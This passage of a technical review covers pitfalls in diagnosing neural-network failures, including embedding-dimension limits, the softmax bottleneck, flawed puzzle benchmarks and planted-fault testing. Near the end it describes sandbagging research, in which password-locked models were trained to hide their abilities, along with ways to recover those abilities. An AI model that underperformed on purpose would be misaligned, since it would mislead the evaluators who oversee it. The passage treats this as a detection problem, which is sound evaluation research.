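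5. Rank the documents with this x, return as many as there are relevant ones, and calculate the recall.
6. Average the result over all queries.

Each ξ measures how far x falls short on one requirement, and α sets the penalty for falling short. If every ξ is zero, x retrieves exactly the right documents. Otherwise the true ceiling may be higher than the calculated one, because the method may have missed a better vector.

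Wikum and colleagues calculated ceilings for 20 datasets, using DistilBERT, a small encoder with 768 dimensions, and Qwen3-Embedding-4B, a larger one with 2,560. On held-out queries, the ceiling exceeded 95% for 17 of the datasets with both encoders. They then fine-tuned the query encoders. Results for the larger model on five of the datasets follow.

| Dataset | Relevant documents per query | Ceiling | Recall, training queries | Recall, held-out queries |
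|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMIT | 2.0 | 100% | 100% | 6.8% |
| Economics questions | 7.8 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 27.6% |
| SciFact | 1.1 | 100% | 100% | 76.6% |
| Quora | 1.6 | 98.4% | 94.2% | 77.0% |
| TREC-COVID | 493.5 | 73.7% | 58.3% | 47.0% |

TREC-COVID has the lowest ceiling, as we would expect from the theory. It has about 494 relevant documents per query, so 2k + 1 is about 988, which is more than DistilBERT's 768 dimensions, and DistilBERT's ceiling was only 49.3%. On the other datasets in the table, the vectors could represent nearly all the right answers, and the encoder learned the training queries but did much worse on new ones.

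The 6.8% score on LIMIT is even weaker than it looks, because all the answers come from the same 46 documents. A model that had learned only to guess among those documents would score 4.3%. A fine-tuned multi-vector model, GTE-ModernColBERT, scored 99.8% on the same held-out queries.

A high ceiling doesn't show that the document vectors contain the information a query encoder needs. If each of LIMIT's 50,000 documents had a random vector of 768 numbers, unrelated to its text, the sum of any two documents' vectors, scaled to length 1, would score about 0.71 with each of them. Its scores with the other documents would be near 0, with a standard deviation of 0.036. The ceiling would therefore be 100%, yet no query encoder could work out the answers to new questions. The ranking SVM is given each query's answers, so it can fit them without that information, much as a powerful probe can memorise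 its training items. Its result rules out a lack of capacity in the index, but the fault could still lie in the document encoder, the query encoder or both. Running the same calculation on shuffled document vectors would show how much of the ceiling depends on what they encode.

Testers can also calculate ceilings at other points in a search system. Large systems save time by searching the index approximately. *VecDBLens* (2026) measures recall with an exact search, using the encoder's own query vectors, and then compares the approximate search with that figure. Any drop comes from the index. Combining this with the ranking SVM would divide the lost recall into three parts: what no query vector could have retrieved, what the encoder's query vectors missed, and what the approximate search lost.

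### What success on LIMIT depends on

Despite its near-perfect score, the multi-vector model isn't better at search in general. After fine-tuning, it scored 19.7% on the economics questions, against 27.6% for the single-vector model, and the two were about equal on SciFact. Systems that can match a word in the query with the same word in a document have an advantage on LIMIT.

Weller and colleagues attribute BM25's success to its very high dimension, since it effectively uses one number for every word in the vocabulary. When they replaced the items in the small set's documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score dropped by more than 89%, compared with 38.9% for Qwen3. BM25 still had one number per word, so its high dimension had helped only when the queries and documents used the same words.

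In *Generative Retrieval Overcomes Limitations of Dense Retrieval but Struggles with Identifier Ambiguity*, Bracher and Vakulenko (2026) tested systems in which a language model generates phrases and an index finds the documents that contain them. The best system reached a recall@2 of 95.8% on LIMIT without training on it. When they added irrelevant documents that share words with the relevant ones but differ in meaning, recall@2 fell to 51% for these systems and 21% for BM25.

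Nobody has refuted the theorem, so the dispute is about whether it explains the models' failures on LIMIT. A fixed dimension does make some sets of results unreachable once k or the required margin is large enough. But LIMIT's answers fit in far fewer dimensions than the tested models have, so the theorem doesn't explain why they fail. Dimension can still affect ordinary search, and *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026) derives formulas that predict retrieval performance from it. This effect need not come from a geometric limit, because wider vectors may also be easier to train.

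### When a solution exists but training can't find it

Training may be unable to find a good query encoder even when one exists. Wikum and colleagues proved this by constructing a search task in which each document has a short binary code. A hidden rule turns each query into a code, and the relevant documents are those whose codes are nearest to it. Each bit of the query's code depends on whether the query contains an odd or even number of certain keywords.

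Suppose the first bit is 1 when a query contains exactly one of the words "insulated" and "lightweight", and 0 otherwise. The bit is 1 for "waterproof insulated jacket". Adding "lightweight" changes it to 0, although the query has hardly changed. If one word affects several bits, replacing it can lead to a completely different set of documents.

A small network with one hidden layer can compute these codes exactly, but a learner that uses only averages over the training data cannot distinguish many of the possible rules. Wikum and colleagues proved that the number of measurements such a learner needs to do better than random guessing grows exponentially with vocabulary size. Under certain conditions, this result applies to gradient descent on batches of examples.

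The obstacle is the learning method rather than a lack of data. An algorithm that examines individual examples can recover the rule by solving a system of linear equations, using only about twice as many examples as there are keywords. The researchers describe the task as contrived, and few real searches depend on whether a query has an odd number of certain words. They also say that their low scores on real datasets may partly reflect their fine-tuning setup, which used one learning rate and 3,000 steps. The proof therefore shows that training can fail in this way, but not that it did so on LIMIT.

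### The softmax bottleneck

Language models choose the next word in much the same way as a search system chooses a document. The last hidden layer produces a vector h of D numbers for the text so far. The output layer stores a vector for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary and scores each token by its inner product with h. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(v \mid h) = \frac{\exp(\langle w_v, h \rangle)}{\sum_u \exp(\langle w_u, h \rangle)}$$

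The scores for all texts and tokens again form a table whose rank is at most D. Each log-probability is a score minus a constant for its row, so the table of log-probabilities has a rank of at most D + 1. If the table of true log-probabilities has a higher rank, the model cannot match it exactly. Yang and colleagues described this limit, known as the softmax bottleneck, in 2018.

*Why do small language models underperform?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) uses the limit that vector dimension sets on next-word prediction to explain a decline in Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. The models with up to 410 million weights got worse late in training, even on text from their own training collection. The 160-million-weight model's score on a set of science questions fell from 79.6% at its best checkpoint to 73.4% at the final one. Around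 the time of the decline, the small models' last-layer vectors began to point in similar directions, and a single direction came to dominate the output layer's weights.

To test the effect of rank, Godey and colleagues froze several language models and trained new output layers for them. They limited the rank of each layer's weight matrix to r by writing it as a product, $W = AB$, with inner dimension r. Predictions became noticeably worse when r was below about 1,000, whatever the size of the model. They also built tables of next-word frequencies from real text. Approximating these tables at rank 1,000 to 2,000 removed half of the error, but the error became negligible only at ranks of 10,000 to 15,000.

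These results show that a narrow output layer can hurt predictions, but they don't explain why a model would get worse during training. The small models had the same number of dimensions at their best checkpoint as at the end, so their output layers could still express the better predictions. The decline must involve how training changed the weights.

### The output layer as a limit on training

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, focused their explanation on training. They first showed that the limit on expressivity is milder than it seems. With D = 1, all the tokens lie on a line, and a token in the middle can never get the highest score. With D = 2 or more, a model can approximate the correct probability of the most likely token in every context as closely as desired, however large the vocabulary.

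Their main argument applies the same rank limit to the training signal. After each prediction, training calculates how every token's score should change, which gives V numbers. The rest of the network receives only D numbers, because the signal passes back through the output layer. Let H be the table of hidden vectors and W the output weights. A small training step changes the table of scores by approximately

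$$\Delta L \approx \Delta H\, W^\top + H\, \Delta W^\top$$

Each term has rank at most D, so the change has rank at most 2D. Godey and Artzi prove that under mild conditions, the ideal change has rank close to V. With 4,096 dimensions and 49,152 tokens, one step can combine at most 8,192 independent patterns of change, whereas the ideal step may need almost 49,152.

They measured the loss in five model families and report that 95% to 99% of the signal's norm (its length as a vector) disappears at the output layer. More of the signal survives than these percentages suggest, because the lost and surviving parts are at right angles, so their lengths don't add up to 100%. If the lost part is 98% as long as the whole signal, the surviving part is 20% as long, since $0.98^2 + 0.20^2 \approx 1$. This agrees with the similarity of 0.1 to 0.3 they found between the signal before and after the loss.

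Also, no adjustment to the hidden vector could have produced the changes in the lost part with the current output weights, so the measurement doesn't show that the earlier layers missed anything they could have used. The case therefore depends more on the training experiments.

In the first experiment, Godey and Artzi trained eight models with about 2 billion weights each. All had the same Transformer, but each had an output layer with a different bottleneck width, from 32 to 4,096 numbers. The widest model needed 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the narrowest had after 11 billion, so it learned about 16 times as fast. Even widening the bottleneck from 2,048 to 4,096 raised the final benchmark average by 0.55 points. This is good evidence that width matters, but the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, because a narrow output layer also limits what a model can express.

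The second experiment used a synthetic task, SpamLang, designed to separate them. Each sequence repeats a single symbol, and the model only has to copy it. A Transformer with two or more dimensions can do this almost perfectly for any vocabulary. Godey and Artzi trained models with 576 dimensions on 41 million tokens, with vocabularies of 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. Learning became harder as the vocabulary grew, and with the largest one, no learning rate they tried worked properly.

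Expressivity can't explain that failure, but a lack of examples might. The amount of training data stayed the same as the vocabulary grew, so each symbol appeared about 40,000 times with the smallest vocabulary and about 300 times with the largest. Those 300 appearances came from far fewer than 300 sequences, because every sequence repeats its symbol. Keeping the number of sequences per symbol constant, or widening the model while keeping the vocabulary fixed, would test the explanation better.

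Godey and Artzi tried three ways of easing the bottleneck without redesigning the output layer, and all three slowed learning. More expressive output layers from earlier research wouldn't solve the problem, because their training signal still passes through D numbers. The 2026 experiments measured how fast models learn over 11 billion tokens, whereas Pythia's small models declined late in a run of 300 billion. The new explanation fits that decline better than limited expressivity does, but it still needs to be tested on models trained for that long.

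## Errors in the inference from failure to cause

Several of the diagnoses above changed when someone checked the test items, repeated the training or added a control. Skipping any of these steps can lead to a wrong explanation of why a network fails, whatever the architecture or feature under study.

### Faulty tests: the "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. They used four puzzles whose size N the tester can choose.

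- In Tower of Hanoi, the model moves N disks from one peg to another with the help of a third. It may move one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has $2^N - 1$ moves.
- In Checker Jumping, N red and N blue checkers swap sides on a line with one empty space, which takes $(N+1)^2 - 1$ moves.
- In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
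- In Blocks World, the model rearranges stacks of blocks.

A program checked every move. Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew and dropped to almost zero beyond a certain size. Near that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were mostly well below their limit of 64,000 tokens. The team concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning.

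Lawsen (2025) blamed the test in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by the AI model Claude Opus. The clearest fault was in River Crossing, where the Apple team used a boat for three with six or more pairs and counted every answer to those puzzles as a failure. The puzzles were impossible, because a boat for $k$ people is enough for $N$ pairs only if $k \ge 4$ or $N \le 2k - 1$, a rule given in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025).

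The revised version of the Apple paper leaves those puzzles out. Most models had already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 crossings, so part of the result stands. But when *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* used only solvable puzzles, models solved some with more than 100 pairs. Under the rule above, puzzles that large need a boat that holds at least four, which allows many more legal crossings. The two results can therefore both be right, and the number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty.

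Lawsen found another mismatch in Blocks World. The team prompted models for the shortest solution, but the program accepted any valid one. A model that followed the prompt was therefore attempting a much harder task than the one the team scored.

The argument about Tower of Hanoi concerned the length of the answer, which Lawsen estimated at ten tokens per move. The table shows this estimated length and how often a model would solve the puzzle if it had a fixed probability of making each move correctly.

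| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Solved, 99% per move | Solved, 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | under 0.01% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | about 0% | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | about 0% | 0.03% |

The solution for 13 disks doesn't fit within 64,000 tokens, and Shojaee and colleagues removed all puzzles with more than 12. But the models were already failing at about eight disks, where the solution is short. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models chose to stop early, citing an output in which a model wrote that it would stop to keep the answer from getting too long.

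An answer cut short in this way would contain only legal moves, so stopping early can't explain answers that contain illegal ones. Shojaee and colleagues report that the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within the first 100 of 1,023 with ten. *BeyondBench* (2025) reports a similar case from Qwen3-4B, a small model without extended reasoning. With seven disks, its answer included an illegal move at step 23 and a statement at step 63 that it had finished, although the puzzle needs 127 moves.

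Occasional slips are a better rival explanation. As the table shows, a fixed rate of slips produces a sudden collapse as disks are added, even though the model is just as reliable on each move. Shojaee and colleagues replied that DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at temperature zero, a setting that removes the random choice between possible next tokens. But a model can make slips without randomness. Tower of Hanoi also has only one starting position for each number of disks, so repeated runs at temperature zero add little to the first.

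A fixed error rate per move doesn't fit all the results, though. If the first mistake typically comes near move 40, a model should complete the 31 moves for five disks only about half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always completed them. The error rate per move therefore seems to rise with the number of disks.

Lawsen also asked four models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded, though there were few trials. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are well known and probably occur in the training data. However, their own experiment also suggests that the models knew the method but had trouble carrying it out, since accuracy did not improve when the prompt included the method. Providing the method didn't help with Checker Jumping either, which is a less familiar puzzle. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* reports that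 models still failed at around eight disks when guided through the puzzle in stages. The evidence thus supports a narrower diagnosis than the original one, namely that these models, from the first half of 2025, were unreliable at carrying out long procedures by hand.

### Variation between training runs

A sound test can still mislead if the researcher trains only one network. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MultiNLI, the collection of premise-hypothesis pairs used in the inoculation experiments. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the final classification layer.

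McCoy and colleagues tested 100 networks on ordinary MultiNLI items, and all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They then tested the same networks on HANS, a diagnostic test set for sentence structure. One subset of HANS swaps subject and object, so a network must recognise that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on this subset ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

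A researcher who tested one of the worst networks could have concluded that BERT cannot represent who did what to whom, but might have reported a partial success after testing one of the best. The ordinary scores did not reveal this difference, because ignoring word order in such cases rarely causes errors on the training data.

More test items don't solve this problem, because they measure the same network more precisely. Suppose scores on a slice vary between runs with a standard deviation of s, and a researcher trains each of two architectures n times. The 95% margin of error for the difference between their averages is approximately

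$$1.96\, s \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error on the difference between two conditions is 19 points with five runs per condition and 9 points with 20. This could explain why Boesch and Wee's apparent 32-point effect in three runs shrank to 4 points over 20.

Training a large language model is expensive, so developers rarely repeat it with the same settings. A diagnosis of such a model is usually based on one run, so it may be correct for that model but wrong about the architecture. Repeating only the fine-tuning is cheaper but doesn't reveal variation from pretraining.

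### Repairs taken as proof

When a repair removes a failure, some part of it must have mattered, but most repairs change several things at once. Attention, for example, improved the translation of long sentences, but it also gave the training signal a shorter path. To find out which change mattered, researchers can use a placebo repair, which copies everything about the repair except the property they believe is responsible.

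In *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures*, Jahan, Rajput and colleagues (2026) used this control on DEFault++, their program for finding implementation faults in Transformers. It measures the Transformer's behaviour during training, such as how widely attention spreads over the tokens, and predicts which component is faulty. A small graph network inside the program passes information between groups of measurements. Its links follow the flow of data through a Transformer, so the measurements of one component can affect how the program uses those of the next.

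The table gives the program's F1 score for identifying the faulty component with different links. F1 here is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the program's answers that are right) and recall (the share of faults it identifies), averaged over the components.

| Links between measurement groups | Encoder models | Decoder models |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the flow of data | 0.850 | 0.868 |
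| Same number of links, rewired at random | 0.770 | 0.807 |
| Random graph of similar density | 0.754 | 0.796 |
| No message passing | 0.742 | 0.788 |

Without the two placebo graphs, Jahan and colleagues might have credited the whole gain of 0.108 on encoder models to the correct links. Rewired links produced 0.028 of it, so about a quarter of the gain came from passing messages at all, and the rest depended on where the links led. They point out that this doesn't show that faults spread along those links in a trained network.

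Researchers can also run the experiment in reverse by adding the suspected cause to a network that doesn't have the failures. If the diagnosis is right, the same failures should appear, mainly on the same slice.

People can also choose the right repair for the wrong reason. Jahan and colleagues asked 21 participants to choose repairs for four real faults, and each participant saw the program's diagnosis for two of them. For three of the faults, the program had named the right component but the wrong root cause. On these three, participants chose the correct repair in 26 of 33 attempts with the diagnosis and 16 of 30 without it. Naming the component may have been enough to help, or any diagnosis may have encouraged people to look more closely. Testing a group given randomly chosen diagnoses would help separate these explanations.

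### Slices chosen after seeing the errors

A researcher who compares enough slices will usually find one with a poor score, even if the errors are random. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a method that looks for types of image that a classifier handles badly, without a person naming the types in advance.

1. Run the classifier on the test images and record which ones it gets wrong.
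2. Turn each image into a vector with a CLIP-type network.
3. Subtract the average vector of the image's class, so that the remainder mostly describes the surroundings.
4. Group images with similar remainders into clusters.
5. Show ten images from each cluster to a vision-language model and ask for five descriptions of what they have in common.

A breed classifier was right on 90% of 887 dog photographs. The method found nine clusters and left 53% of the photographs unclustered. In the worst cluster, the classifier was right on 71% of the photographs, and the description mentioned cluttered backgrounds and "low resolution/blur". A reader might naturally conclude that blur causes errors.

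But that cluster has only 14 images, of which the classifier got four wrong. If its true accuracy there were 90%, it would still make four or more errors about 4.4% of the time. With nine clusters, the chance that at least one would look this bad is roughly

$$1 - (1 - 0.044)^9 \approx 33\%$$

A common correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives about 0.56% here. The classifier would have had to misclassify six of the 14 images to meet that threshold.

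Fresh items are a better safeguard. If the original images suggest that blur is a problem, the researcher can test that one hypothesis on a new set of blurred photographs. A hundred new images would be enough to distinguish a score of 71% from 90%. The photographs in the cluster may have other things in common, so to test whether blur is the cause, the researcher could also blur photographs that the classifier gets right.

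### Automated searches and causes written by models

Some systems generate new test items as well as grouping the failures. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, start with questions from existing tests and have a language model write new ones. The system either moves to a new topic or makes small changes to an earlier question. To choose which earlier question v to build on, it calculates

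$$\frac{E(v)}{N(v)} + \beta \sqrt{\frac{\log N(u)}{N(v)}}$$

N(v) is the number of questions the system has already derived from v, E(v) is how many of those the tested model got wrong, and u is the question from which v was derived. The first term favours questions whose variants often cause errors, and the second favours questions the system has rarely tried. The constant β sets the balance between the two terms.

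Because the system searches for errors, its error rates don't estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use. The search also tends to find faulty items, since a wrong answer key makes a correct answer look like an error. Human annotators judged 93.6% of the answer keys to be correct. In one experiment, GPT-5.2 had an average error rate of 29%. If 6.4% of the keys in that experiment were also wrong, the faulty keys could account for up to about a fifth of the model's apparent errors.

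After the search, a language model describes each error, and the system clusters the questions together with these descriptions. For each cluster, the system then gives a language model typical failures, failures at the cluster's edge, and the most similar questions that the tested model got right. The language model uses these to write a description of the "failure mode".

Five annotators gave these descriptions an average of 4.27 out of 5 for faithfulness. This means that the examples supported the descriptions, but a description can fit its examples without naming the cause of the failures. If all the failed questions in a cluster are long and contain dates, a description that attributes the failures to dates will fit every example, even if length is the problem. Contrasting the failed questions with correctly answered ones makes such mistakes less likely, but new minimal pairs would be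 needed to test whether the named property causes the failures. The descriptions also leave out many failures, since between 32% and 51% of the cases fitted no cluster. One cluster for GPT-5.2 concerned hyperfine splitting, a topic in spectroscopy. A developer can learn from this where the model fails, but not why.

Huang and colleagues also trained models on the failures they found. Scores rose on other error-prone questions and stayed stable on ordinary ones. This is useful to a developer, but it doesn't confirm the descriptions, because the training used the questions themselves and could have worked whatever caused the errors. Part of the gain may also be chance, because if the error-prone questions include some that a model happened to miss once, it will get some of them right on a second attempt without any training.

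Alblas and colleagues checked their descriptions against defects they had added themselves. They gave each dog photograph one of five defects: motion blur, rain, artificial snow, black bars or a blacked-out area. This cut the classifier's accuracy from 90% to 38%. The method sorted every image into one of three clusters. Rain and snow shared a cluster, bars had their own, and motion blur was mostly grouped with blacked-out areas. The descriptions included "vertical occlusion" for the bars and "blur" for the last cluster, but also "indoor", which was not consistently true of the images.

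The descriptions were less useful on real military footage. In a set of 289 vehicle images from three videos, one cluster came almost entirely from a single low-quality video, and the classifier was right on only 44% of the cluster's images. The vision-language model described the cluster as "silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting" and did not mention the poor quality. Even a correct description would have needed testing, because anything else peculiar to that video could also have caused the errors. Descriptions written by models are therefore best treated as suggestions for what to test next.

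### Ability without performance

A low score can come from how a tester poses a task. Llama 3's accuracy at counting letters ranged from 22% to 55% depending on the wording of the question. The answer format can matter too, as when Lawsen asked for a program instead of a list of moves. But success in a new format doesn't always show that the old score was misleading, since the new format may test something else. Writing a familiar program requires knowing a procedure, whereas listing 255 moves also requires following it without error.

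Testers can also mistake a refusal for inability. If a model declines to answer chemistry questions because they seem dangerous, and the scoring program marks every refusal as wrong, the model will get a low score even if it knows the answers. Testers can avoid this by counting refusals separately and repeating the test with harmless questions that need the same knowledge.

Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, is harder to detect because the answers may look like real mistakes. A model could underperform this way if its training or instructions reward a low score. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) simulated this by training language models to use certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. A tester without the password would have concluded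 that the abilities were missing.

Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often fully recovered the hidden abilities. It sometimes also recovered abilities that the demonstrations didn't cover. This is stronger evidence that the network already had them, because a few examples of one task are unlikely to teach it another. The method was less reliable without good demonstrations, so failing to recover an ability doesn't prove that it is absent. A model that had learned to underperform in some other way might also resist fine-tuning more than these models did.

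When inoculation by fine-tuning closes a gap with a few examples, another possible explanation is that the model already had the ability but did not show it.

### Testing a diagnostic method on planted faults

The true cause of a natural failure cannot be known for certain, so it is hard to measure how often a diagnostic method is right. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting faults themselves, as Sarkar did with the dSprites drawings. An earlier example is *MD tree* (2024), which uses the loss landscape (how the loss changes as the weights change) to predict whether a network failed because of a bad training setting, too small a model or too little data. It was right 87.7% of the time when tested on networks trained on a different dataset. However, a method that chooses from a fixed list of causes will always pick one of them, even when the true cause is not on the list.

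Jahan and colleagues built a much larger collection of planted faults to train and test DEFault++. They wrote 52 code changes, each introducing one of 45 root causes into a Transformer. One sets the query weights in attention to zero, another shifts the position numbers of the tokens, and a third makes a decoder read stored keys and values from the wrong place. They applied the changes to seven models with 66 to 125 million weights, producing 4,096 faulty versions.

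The researchers fine-tuned each faulty version and its healthy counterpart with the same five random seeds, to separate the fault's effect from ordinary variation between runs. They kept a fault only if the faulty network did worse in all five pairs, which would happen by chance once in $2^5 = 32$ cases. This left 2,778 faulty examples, and they added an equal number of healthy ones. The whole process took 54,850 training runs.

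The table compares results on planted faults with results on real faults from public software projects. The team collected 20 real faults and managed to reproduce 11 of them.

| Task | Planted faults (F1) | Real faults |
|---|---|---|
| Detect that there is a fault | 0.826–0.909 | 8 of 11 |
| Name the faulty component | 0.850–0.868 | 8 of 11 |
| Name the root cause | 0.851–0.867 | 4 of 11 |

One of the 11 cases crashed before DEFault++ could take measurements. Even without it, the program named the root cause in only four of ten cases. Each component has between two and five possible root causes on the list, so someone who knew the right component and guessed the cause would be correct 20% to 50% of the time. DEFault++ was right in four of the eight cases in which it had found the component, which is hardly better. The sample is small, so with four successes in 11, the true rate could plausibly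 be anywhere from 11% to 69%.

Planted faults may be easier to diagnose than naturally occurring ones, partly because of how the test cases were selected. The team discarded 1,318 faults, almost a third, because they had no reliable effect on performance, as well as healthy networks that happened to differ significantly from their counterparts. This made the labels more trustworthy but removed many of the borderline cases that a developer would find hardest to judge.

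Each planted example also has only one fault, whereas real software may have several that hide or strengthen one another. The team tested the program on combinations of model and task that it had not seen in training, but the faults came from the same 52 code changes. The program could have learned to recognise a particular change instead of the general cause behind it. Testing it on code changes left out of training would check this.

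One real fault suggests that DEFault++ can sometimes diagnose faults that differ from the planted ones it was trained on. In Hugging Face's Diffusers library, a function merged three sets of attention weights into one to save time, but fine-tuning continued to adjust the old, separate weights, which no longer affected the output. Training therefore appeared normal but had no effect. The planted version of this root cause instead stopped updates to weights that were still in use. In both cases the weights in use hardly changed, and DEFault++ identified the root cause correctly.

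The program missed other real faults because they didn't affect the measurements it takes during fine-tuning. One appeared only when a model generated text and reused stored keys and values, and another depended on how the computing software arranged numbers in memory. A score on planted faults therefore applies to faults that resemble the planted ones and affect something the method measures.
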